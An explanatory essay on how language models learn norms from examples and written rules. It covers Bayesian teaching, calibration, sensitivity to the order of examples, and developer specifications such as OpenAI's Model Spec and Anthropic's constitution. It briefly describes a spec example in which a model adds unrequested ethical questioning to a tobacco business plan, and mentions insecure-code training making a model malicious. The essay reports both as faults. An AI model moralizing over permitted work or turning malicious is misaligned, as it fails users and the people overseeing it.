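To find out whether a model is as unsure as it should be, researchers need a task with a known posterior. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used flight recommendations. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which one the user preferred. The user's choice depended on hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. There were 624 possible users, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to calculate the exact probability of each after every round. The table shows how often each assistant's recommendation matched the user's choice on new sets of flights. Random guessing would match a third of the time.

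| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers | 57% | 76% |

Most models barely improved after the first round, and neither giving them 30 rounds nor telling them to reason step by step helped much. People improved more than most models, but they too performed far worse than the Bayesian Assistant. All the models are old now, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether newer reasoning models would benefit from the same training.

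The training result is surprising because the Bayesian Assistant was often wrong, especially in early rounds. Qiu and colleagues suggest that copying its guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and update gradually. The correct answers, by contrast, include information that no assistant could have had yet. Similarly, a model trained on the moderators' true verdict about shoes after one removed post would learn to guess their rule. Training it on a Bayesian learner's verdict would instead teach it what conclusions one post supports.

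The training also helped with tasks it hadn't covered. Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37 to 66 percent for hotels and from 54 to 73 percent for online shopping. Both gains were larger than those from training on correct answers. Every assistant did worse with 500 real people than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. But with real users, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant did better than the Bayesian Assistant, which treated each choice as either compatible or incompatible with a set of preferences, so one careless choice could rule out the right set.

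A model can recommend the right flight with 40 percent or 99 percent confidence, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it is suitably unsure. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared the trained Gemma models' probabilities for the three flights with those of the Bayesian Assistant. The entropy of the Bayesian-trained model's probabilities correlated with the assistant's at 0.61, so the assistant's uncertainty accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in the model's. For the model trained on correct answers, the correlation was 0.30. Both models were more decisive than the assistant, and both agreed with it less often when the assistant was less sure.

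Tsvilodub and colleagues then used each model's internal activity to estimate how it represented the user's preferences. When they fed these estimates into the exact calculation, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose from 84 to 86 percent for the Bayesian-trained model, and from 69 to 78 percent for the model trained on correct answers. The second model's internal activity evidently contained information about the user that the model wasn't using.

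The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to represent different preferences, then checked whether the recommendations changed only when they should have. The Bayesian-trained model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, while the other model scored 0.52, close to chance. Researchers who find suitable uncertainty about norms inside a model therefore still have to check whether it affects the model's verdicts.

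### Which measures have passed a test

Token probabilities are the measure best tested against a known posterior, through the flights and the coin flips in Gupta and colleagues' study. These comparisons often show that models are miscalibrated, and by how much. In a demanding test of stated probabilities, Filbry and colleagues found that three models were nearly exact when they could reason first. Qiu and colleagues tested stated beliefs less directly by asking models to rate a user's preferences from 1 to 5. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally better than the ones the models made themselves.

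The evidence for sampled rules is weaker. Ellis's reweighted rules matched people's judgments, and Choudhury and colleagues' filtered guesses won games, but neither result shows that the probabilities were right. The questions their models chose don't show this either, because the program calculated the gains from the models' own probabilities. None of these studies compared repeated verdicts with a known posterior.

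No one appears to have validated any of the measures on norms. Researchers could reasonably start with the forum, using a prompt that states the prior for each rule, the possible posts and how the moderators chose the removals. They could apply all five measures to the same model.

### Confidence in moral verdicts

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that learning from examples in a prompt often makes calibration worse. Its method uses the examples, whose correct labels are known, as a small test of the model, and trains a separate program to adjust the model's probabilities. The program was trained on three models and ten tasks and also worked on others. A removal page would make a poor test of this kind because every label on it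 is the same.

Post-training can also make calibration much worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Calibration on moral verdicts could worsen in the same way, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of safety training from the rest of post-training.

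Moral verdicts are also harder to score. Researchers can check a prediction about what a group allows against the group's own verdicts, but there is no agreed standard for what is right. They can still compare how often models and people decline to choose. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people deciding which patient should receive a kidney often expressed indecision when the considerations were closely balanced, while language models rarely did. This suggests that the models are overconfident, though they may also answer decisively because they were trained to give users an answer. High confidence doesn't mean a verdict is stable either, since Kim and Flanigan's models often abandoned confident moral answers after a single misleading remark.

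No published study seems to isolate the effect of safety training on confidence in moral verdicts. The example of the office where people might be allowed to take one another's lunches could test this. Given the prior and the rate of objections stated in the prompt, the correct probability that the office allows it is 0.39 after three lunches are taken and nobody objects. If a base model and a helpful-only version both gave about 0.40 but the finished model gave 0.05, safety training would be the likely cause of its overconfidence.

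## Whether the order of examples changes the norm a model learns

A language model reads the posts on a removal page in the order they're listed. If that order carries no information about the rule, shuffling the list shouldn't change what a reader learns. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. A Bayesian learner that treats cases as exchangeable ignores their order whatever its prior is, so researchers can use shuffling to test whether in-context learning is Bayesian without knowing a model's prior.

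### Three cases in six orders

Suppose the forum's newcomer again gives the advertising rule a probability of 0.7 and the software rule 0.3. The moderators sometimes make mistakes, so no single case proves either rule. Say a removed shoe advertisement multiplies the odds of the advertising rule by 4, a removed holiday cottage advertisement multiplies them by 3, and a sofa advertisement that the moderators leave up halves them.

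The newcomer's belief rises to 0.90 if the shoes come first but falls to 0.54 if the sofa does. After all three cases, the odds are 7/3 × 4 × 3 × 1/2, or 14 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so all six orders lead to 0.93.

This works because each case depends only on the rule and not on the other cases. The converse also holds, by a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti that *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses. If a learner treats an unlimited series of cases as exchangeable, its probabilities must have the form

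P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ P(h) × P(x₁ | h) × … × P(xₙ | h)

with an integral in place of the sum if there are infinitely many hypotheses. Such a learner is therefore equivalent to a Bayesian with some prior. A model whose answers change when the cases are shuffled doesn't match any prior of this kind, which partly answers the objection that almost any behavior looks Bayesian if researchers get to choose the prior.

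### The martingale property

A related test looks at how a learner expects its own predictions to change. Suppose a learner thinks there is a probability p that the next verdict will be "yes". The martingale property requires that

p = p × (prediction after "yes") + (1 − p) × (prediction after "no")

For example, a learner with an estimate of 0.6 that would move to 0.8 after "yes" and 0.3 after "no" has an average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.60, so it passes. A learner at 0.6 that would move to 0.9 or 0.4 has an average of 0.70 and fails. It could raise its estimate from 0.6 to 0.7 just by imagining the next verdict.

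Every exchangeable learner has the martingale property, but some learners with the property still depend on the order of examples. The table compares two learners with the property that both start with a 0.6 probability of "yes". One keeps a count, as if it had already seen 0.6 of a "yes" and 0.4 of a "no". The other moves its probability halfway toward 1 after each "yes" and halfway toward 0 after each "no".

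| Verdicts seen | Learner that counts | Learner that moves halfway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "No" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Yes", then "no" | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| "No", then "yes" | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Both learners pass the martingale test at every step, but only the one that counts examples is unaffected by their order. The other resembles the models in Gupta and colleagues' coin study that gave most weight to the latest flip. Passing the test therefore doesn't settle whether a learner is an exact Bayesian learner of this kind, although failing it rules that out.

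### Tests on six models

The best-known use of the martingale test is in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). Falck, Wang and Holmes imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The trial is designed so that the order of the patients doesn't matter. If the model's prediction for patient 100 changes, on average, when it first generates results for patients 51 to 99, it has produced new "knowledge" without new data, which they call an introspective hallucination.

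They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model read a series of observations and continued it many times. The researchers then calculated two statistics:

- The first measures whether the average generated value drifts as the continuation gets longer. For the bell-curve data described below, they also checked the average of the squared values.
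- The second measures whether one generated value predicts the change between two later ones.

Both should be near zero, so Falck and colleagues checked whether they fell within the range a Bayesian model produced when generating continuations the same way.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, with heads 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 often failed |
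| The same coin flips | 50 | 100 | More failures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Every model shown failed clearly except GPT-3.5, which deviated in other runs |
| Patients described in words, 70 percent of them ill if they had a symptom and 30 percent if not | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

Falck and colleagues used a third statistic to test whether the models became more certain as they saw more data. They estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured how widely the estimates varied. For a Bayesian learner, four times as many flips should roughly halve this spread. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian pattern. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is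 Bayesian.

The results rule out exact Bayesian inference in these models, but they show less about how a model would learn from three removed posts. The researchers note that a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long continuation. If the chance is 1 percent, 22 percent of 25-step continuations and 63 percent of 100-step continuations will contain at least one error. A single verdict on a shoe advertisement doesn't require a long continuation, so errors wouldn't build up in this way. The models in the tests above also saw at least 50 observations, and all of these models are now several generations old.

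### What order sensitivity costs

A reply came from Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian learners, but argue that the useful question is how much worse their predictions are as a result. They measure this in bits, using the extra penalty a model pays for giving too little probability to what happens next. They also prove that

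average error of single orders = error of the averaged prediction + cost of using one order

The averaged prediction is the average of the model's probabilities over many orders of the same examples. Suppose the correct probability that a post is forbidden is 0.6, and a model gives 0.5 for half the orders and 0.7 for the other half. The averaged prediction is then 0.6, which is exactly right, but the prediction from a single order is off by about 0.03 bits.

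On coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions after 256 examples in a single order were 0.020 bits worse than a Bayesian learner's, and its probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. Averaging over orders reduced the error to about 0.002 bits, although the paper calculates the two figures slightly differently.

Averaging alone can't show that a model is Bayesian, however. A prediction averaged over every order can't depend on order, and by the theorem it does at least as well as a typical single order, even if the model learns badly. The better evidence is that the averaged predictions came close to the right answer. After a few examples, they were closer to a Bayesian learner's than to the raw frequencies. Someone who relies on raw frequencies and has seen one "yes" expects "yes" every time, whereas Qwen, like a Bayesian learner, kept some probability for outcomes it hadn't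 seen. But with four possible symbols and only four examples, which is about as many as someone learning a norm usually has, Qwen2.5-7B's averaged predictions were still 0.116 bits off.

The order of examples can also change the verdict even when the difference in bits is small. If a forum removes any post whose probability of breaking the rules is above 0.65, the model that alternates between 0.5 and 0.7 will remove the same post in half the orders and keep it in the other half.

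Chlon and colleagues also found that the sensitivity to order comes from the signal a transformer usually receives for each word's position. Without that signal, it would struggle to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". When they restarted the position numbers at each coin-flip example, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21, but the predictions got slightly worse. Small networks they trained without any position signal gave the same predictions in every order.

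Training can nearly eliminate sensitivity to the order of examples, at least on simple tasks. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* describes a network that reads examples in sequence and is trained to imitate Bayesian predictions. Shuffling 20 examples ten times hardly changed its predictions.

### From prompt order to moral verdicts

Researchers knew that the order of examples affected a model's performance before they used order to test Bayesian theories. *Order Matters* (2025) recounts that in 2021 Zhao and colleagues changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points just by reordering the examples in its prompt. A year later, Lu and colleagues showed that some orders gave nearly the best results then known on tasks such as judging film reviews, while others did little better than guessing.

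Later models can be much less sensitive to order. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test, with eight worked examples in 16 orders. The probability it assigned to the correct answer varied across orders with a standard deviation of only about 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over the orders left its accuracy at about 70 percent.

Tests of example order are harder to find for moral cases. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in language models, notes that it did not test the effect of presenting dilemmas as examples or in a sequence. No published experiment appears to give a recent model the same labeled moral cases in every order. The available studies reorder something else or vary which cases come first.

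*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the forum case. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no judgments of code, meals and forum comments. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, most of them "yes" or most of them "no". The earlier judgments shifted the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by about twice as much for items on which a model was already unsure. It made no difference whether five one-sided judgments came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout.

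Exchangeability predicts that last result, since the models responded to the mix of earlier verdicts and not to their positions. But the shift was the same size after 5 judgments as after 50, whereas a learner who treated each judgment as new evidence should have shifted further after 50. Temkit says that models move toward their earlier verdicts, but by his formula, his negative average score would mean that they moved away from them, so the direction needs checking. For forum comments alone, the effect was also too small to be sure of.

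Earlier cases can push a verdict in either direction. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash borderline requests, most of them for refunds or insurance payments, along with three similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points. When the researchers left out the decisions, approvals were 26.2 points lower with past cases that deserved approval than with ones that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker beside the stronger cases. Yao and colleagues randomized the order of the cases and didn't measure its effect. But their results suggest that a model that judges cases one after another may be influenced both by its earlier verdicts and by the contrast between cases, and these two effects could partly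 cancel out.

Two other studies changed the order of parts of a single question. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) covers judgments about a man and a woman in scenarios that involve different professions. The order in which the two appeared made no reliable difference to people's judgments, but it made a large difference to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and that difference varied with the profession. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also assign blame differently depending on whether they give their verdict before or after their explanation.

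### Order effects in people

People's moral judgments depend on order too, even among experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they report repeating the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

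Each participant judged two versions of the runaway-train dilemma. One was always Switch, in which someone diverts the train. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a person in front of the train, or Drop, in which someone opens a trapdoor and the person falls through. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| Scenario | Rating when judged first | Rating when judged second |
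|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People rated Switch a point worse after judging Push or Drop, while order changed their ratings of those two scenarios by half a point or less. As a result, 45 percent of people rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, but 24 percent did when Switch came first. Philosophers who specialized in ethics were no more consistent than the others. Asking people to reflect for at least 15 seconds before each answer didn't reduce the effect.

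The evidence that order changes the principles people endorse is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the first study, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed this doctrine after seeing Switch first, compared with 46 percent after seeing Push first. In the larger study, the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a difference well within chance. Order can therefore affect a person's verdicts even if it doesn't affect the norm they would state.

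Order sensitivity alone doesn't make a model unlike people. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people. To resemble people on these dilemmas, a model would have to rate Switch about a point worse after Push, and change its rating of Push much less after Switch. A model would be just as sensitive to order, but in the opposite direction, if it rated Switch better after Push because flipping a switch seems mild by comparison.

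Even a close match on these dilemmas would be weak evidence about norm learning. The participants saw no labeled cases, so they may have tried to be consistent with their own first answer. Giving people and models the same labeled cases in different orders would compare them more directly.

### When order carries information

A learner should sometimes pay attention to order. Suppose six shoe advertisements appear on the forum, and the moderators leave up the first three and remove the last three. The moderators may have changed the rule.

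Suppose the newcomer considers only two explanations. One, with a prior of 0.9, is that the moderators are erratic and remove each shoe advertisement with a probability of one half. The other, with a prior of 0.1, is that they began to forbid shoe advertisements between two of the six posts, with each of the five gaps equally likely. An erratic group would produce this sequence with a probability of 1/64, and a group that changed its rule would produce it with a probability of 1/5. The probability of a rule change therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.59, and the probability that the next shoe advertisement will be removed is 0.79. If the removals had alternated with the advertisements that stayed up, a single rule change couldn't explain them, and the probability of removal for the next one would be 0.5.

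A learner that averaged over all orders of the examples would lose the information in their order. Chlon and colleagues make the same point about any task in which chronology matters. They also gave Qwen a task in which the first example was the relevant one. Restarting the position numbers had made Qwen's coin predictions steadier, but it made its predictions on this task almost as bad as guessing between two answers.

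The order a teacher chooses for examples can also be informative. A parent who scolds a child for shouting in a library, then says nothing when the child whispers, may be using the second case to show where the rule stops. If the same two cases appeared in a randomly ordered record, they would be weaker evidence that the parent meant the child to compare them.

Models trained on human behavior can learn when the order of earlier trials matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shuffled earlier trials from two psychology experiments 50 times for each prediction. In the first, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials didn't matter. In the second, people chose between rewards at different times, and each offer depended on the previous answer, so the order mattered. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions in the first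 experiment but changed them in the second.

The same approach would work for norms. An experimenter could give a model three labeled cases, such as the shoe, cottage and sofa advertisements, in all six orders. Half the prompts would say that the list is in random order and half that it runs from oldest to newest. The model would then judge a new post and state the rule. A model that changes its answers only when told the list is chronological may be inferring that the norm has changed. If it changes them just as much when told the order is random, it is responding to an order that carries no information about the norm.

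## Teaching rules to AI systems by example or by explicit statement

The forum's moderators could spare the newcomer a lot of guessing by writing "No advertising" at the top of the page. Parents seldom spell out a rule's full scope for a child, but someone who deploys an AI system can write as much as they like. A written rule still wouldn't settle everything, because people can read "advertising" in several ways. Suppose three readings are equally likely:

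- The commercial reading forbids advertisements by businesses.
- The selling reading also forbids members to sell their own things.
- The promotion reading forbids all of that, and also forbids members to promote anything they have a stake in, even if it is free.

The table gives the probability that each new post breaks the rule, for three readers with different information. One has only the statement, and another has only the three software advertisements from the removal page. The last has the statement and two borderline cases: a member's post selling an old bicycle, marked "not allowed", and a member's invitation to a charity run, marked "allowed".

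| New post | Statement only | Three software advertisements only | Statement and two borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop advertises shoes | 1 | 0.035 | 1 |
| A member offers an old sofa for sale | 0.67 | 0.02 | 1 |
| A member invites people to her free concert | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A member asks about gardening | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader given only the statement knows the principle but not exactly where it stops applying. A reader given only the three software advertisements has to guess the principle, and so thinks even the shoe shop is probably fine. (The middle column uses the earlier figure of 0.035 for a ban on all advertising and ignores small differences in how many posts the readings cover.) A reader given both the statement and the borderline cases knows what the rule is about and where it stops.

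Adding the software advertisements to the statement would hardly help, because every reading forbids them. The bicycle and the charity run are useful because some readings allow them and others forbid them. Real rules are vague in more than one way, but a few well-chosen cases can still resolve much of the vagueness. Five separate yes-or-no questions about a rule allow 32 readings, and five cases, one for each question, could be enough to identify the intended one.

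### Cases chosen to teach

Borderline cases can mislead a reader who doesn't realize that somebody picked them. Suppose the page states no rule and shows only three removed posts, from members selling a bicycle, a sofa and a phone. The newcomer compares "no private sales", which covers 10 possible posts, with "no sales of any kind", which covers 50. Few forums ban sales by members but allow sales by shops, so the newcomer starts with odds of 20 to 1 against "no private sales".

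If the posts are random draws from everything the moderators removed, they multiply the odds of "no private sales" by 5³, or 125. That brings the odds to about 6 to 1 in favor, an 86 percent chance that shops may advertise. But if the moderators picked the three posts because members kept asking about private sales, they would have picked similar posts under either rule. The odds then stay near 20 to 1 against, and the chance that shops may advertise is only about 5 percent. The moderators may have left out shop ads because they thought it was obvious that those were banned too.

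A learner can infer even more from a teacher who picks examples to be helpful. Psychologists often model such a teacher as more likely to show an example the more it would lead the learner to the right hypothesis:

P(teacher shows x | h) ∝ P(learner infers h | x)

Suppose the newcomer has read "No advertising" and now sees one case, the bicycle, marked "not allowed". If they merely came across this case, they can reject the commercial reading but can't choose between the other two, so they give the free concert a 0.5 probability of breaking the rule. If they think the moderators chose the case to teach the rule, they can also infer that the promotion reading is the less likely of the two, because the charity run would have been a better example of it. No other reading forbids the charity run.

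If the moderators could have shown the shoes, the bicycle, the charity run or the gardening question, the formula gives a 30 percent chance that they would choose the bicycle if they meant the selling reading and a 23 percent chance if they meant the promotion reading. Seeing the bicycle therefore lowers the probability for the concert from 0.5 to 0.43. It would fall to 0 if the moderators always chose the most informative case.

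People who write examples for a model benefit from saying how they chose them. A model that treats hard cases as typical could conclude that the rule covers nothing else. Conversely, a model could mistake an ordinary log of removed posts for examples chosen to teach the rule, and read meaning into the absence of posts that nobody happened to write.

### Norms taught in sentences

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes an earlier system that learns only from statements and uses no large language model. The system parses each sentence and records a behavior, its context, an evaluation (such as "obligatory", "optional" or "impermissible") and a prevalence, from "never" to "continuously". From "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", it learns that stealing is impermissible and that it happens, so it doesn't mistake a common act for an acceptable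 one.

People often give conflicting instructions, so the system treats each sentence as evidence. In one example, a bus driver tells an agent that it may eat on the bus. Two friends tell it not to, a stranger says it should, and a sign says it can. For each sentence, the system assigns a weight of 0.9 to the stated evaluation and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, since no speaker is perfectly reliable. It combines the sentences using Dempster-Shafer theory, a relative of Bayesian probability that doesn't require priors.

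With these numbers, the upper limit on the belief in each evaluation is proportional to 10 to the power of the number of sentences that support it. "Optional" and "impermissible" have two sentences each and "obligatory" has one, so they score 100, 100 and 10. After scaling, the belief is about 0.48 each for "optional" and "impermissible" and about 0.04 for "obligatory". The stranger's opinion counts as much as the sign, which seems wrong. But the system records who said what, so a later version could weigh sources differently.

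In a test, the system recognized the norm in all 100 sentences that stated one, and wrongly found a norm in only 4 of 135 other sentences. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But the questions covered only behaviors and contexts from the training sentences, so the test measured how well the system understood and stored statements. It didn't measure whether the system could extend a rule against yelling in a library to a museum.

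Olson and Forbus also explain why an observed case can be more ambiguous than a statement. A child on her first visit to a restaurant sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. Throwing shells there could be optional or obligatory. In their theory, a learner can assign belief to the pair of possibilities without dividing it between them, whereas the sentence "You may throw shells on the floor" would indicate that it is optional. They left observations like the child's for later work.

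### How developers specify behavior

AI companies now publish long statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Users and developers can't override the rules at the top level, but they can override the guidelines at the bottom with only a hint. For instance, someone who asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

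A model could in theory derive some of these instructions from OpenAI's general goals. The company writes them out anyway, partly to make behavior more predictable. It also regards them as templates for balancing goals when it is hard to put into words how much each one matters, so the instructions serve partly as examples.

The *Model Spec* also contains worked examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these usually pair a compliant answer with a violation, often for a hard request near a decision boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides a plan, while the violation first raises ethical questions for the user to consider. Because both answers respond to the same request, the difference between them is easy to see. A short label identifies the fault as emphasizing the need to justify the business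 ethically. Without this label, a reader might think the fault was failing to begin with the plan.

OpenAI uses relatively few examples and tries to choose ones that expose difficult conflicts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, criticizes the examples for often being set in the "most convenient world". Such examples would be like the shop's shoe advertisement, which doesn't clarify the forum's rule because it breaks the rule under every interpretation.

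OpenAI says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects such as math, but argues that it can't determine how to trade off values about which people disagree. The company has dropped instructions that its models no longer need. For example, the *Model Spec* once advised models to show their work on difficult calculations, which they have since learned to do in training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that a December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and that an August 2026 revision removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning.

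Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and leave more to the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. But they point out that rules often don't cover a situation that comes up, and that following them rigidly can lead to bad outcomes. They want Claude to understand its situation so well that it could usually write the rules itself. They still include a few absolute prohibitions, and think firm rules make most sense where errors would do serious harm or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model.

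Askell and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that Claude is highly capable, so they want to trust its judgment as people trust an experienced professional's. The second is that training on a rule could generalize badly. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't benefit the person, they worry that Claude would conclude that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about helping people, and would behave that way elsewhere. Marks and colleagues use the same inference to explain why training on insecure code can make a model malicious. Explaining the rule could weaken this inference by giving a caring assistant a reason to follow it.

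*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, describes Anthropic's constitution as written in the hope that a model that understands reasons will generalize better than one trained to follow rules. This is plausible, but the constitution doesn't offer a measured comparison to support it. Comparing models trained on the previous constitution with models trained on the new one wouldn't settle the matter either. The previous version was a list of standalone principles, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, but the models trained on the two versions surely differ in many other ways. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same rules, give the reasons to only one copy, and compare how the two handle cases the rules don't mention.

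Giving the reason for a rule also leaves some cases unclear. Suppose the forum's moderators explain that they banned advertising because sellers were crowding out people who wanted advice. A model that knew this could remove a hundred copies of the same recipe, even though they aren't advertising. It could also leave up a single harmless bicycle advertisement, but then it would have to decide how many such advertisements to allow. Two models that understood the reason equally well might choose different limits, and members couldn't predict either one. The moderators might accept this on a small forum but not on one with thousands of sellers looking for loopholes.

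OpenAI and Anthropic both combine rules, reasons and examples. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of the constitution are broad principles, but that it also provides definitions, ranked priorities, hard constraints and examples of choices. The companies differ mainly in what they want a model to do when this guidance doesn't settle a case. OpenAI wants models to follow the applicable instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, while Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the considerations for itself within its hard constraints.

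### Moderation from a written policy

Content moderation programs have traditionally learned from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how people label thousands of pieces of content under a policy, and a classifier, a program that sorts content, learns from the labels. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from the labeled examples. If the policy changes, developers have to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models instead read a policy supplied by the operator and reason about whether a piece of content violates it, so the operator can change the rule by editing the text.

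Even this approach depends on examples. OpenAI first developed it for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The tool learned from these labeled cases how to apply whatever policy it is given in writing.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models with others on three tests. In the first, a model judged each text under several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. The other two tests used OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. For these, the table gives the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

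| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

OpenAI made each safeguard model by further training the gpt-oss model of the same size. For the larger model, this raised its score on the first test by 13.8 percentage points, but its scores on the other two by only about 2.5 points each. Practice in applying policies therefore seems to matter most when a model has to distinguish between several. The first score looks low because the test is strict. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly just under 93 percent of the time, with independent errors, would score 46.3 percent.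 The publicly released models in the table date from August to October 2025, and newer ones may do better.

All six models worked from written policies, so the table doesn't show whether a policy teaches more than examples do. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but gives no figures. The labels may contain details missing from the written policy, or the classifier may have been trained on far more content of that type. Classifiers also need less computing power. OpenAI uses small, fast ones to pick out content that may be relevant and then has Safety Reasoner examine it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total computing power.

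Operators can combine a written policy with examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, an organization that works on open safety tools, recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, descriptions of what is and isn't a violation, and four to six short labeled examples. It recommends choosing examples near the decision boundary, with some on each side, and avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually" in the policy. Early testing suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the models can handle about 10,000.

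One of the guide's sample policies covers dangerous activities for teenagers. It allows the question "Why is the Benadryl Challenge dangerous?" but not a post that urges people to try the challenge. Both are about the challenge, so a model that judged only by topic would get one wrong. Such pairs work like the confidential tip and the press release in the insider trading example.

To measure what the examples add, researchers could test one model on the same posts with the policy alone, the examples alone and both together. They should report borderline posts separately, because even a large effect on those posts would look small in an overall average. Suppose 95 percent of posts are clear and a model judges 99 percent of those correctly in every condition. If examples raise its accuracy on the borderline posts from 50 to 80 percent, its overall accuracy rises only from 96.6 to 98.1 percent.

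Whether examples or explicit statements work better may also depend on the model. In Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments, telling models how biased a coin was helped little, while showing them flips helped a good deal. Models like gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to apply written policies, might show the opposite pattern.

### Written rules and enforced rules

A model that applies a written policy perfectly can still enforce a different rule from the one moderators enforce. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2018) examined millions of Reddit comments that moderators had removed, which can reveal norms missing from a community's posted rules. Some norms held across most of the communities studied, while others were shared by a smaller group or were particular to one community. Wynn and colleagues cite this study when they note that online communities often enforce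 local norms by removing or ignoring posts without explanation. In their debate experiment, models learned little from that kind of silence.

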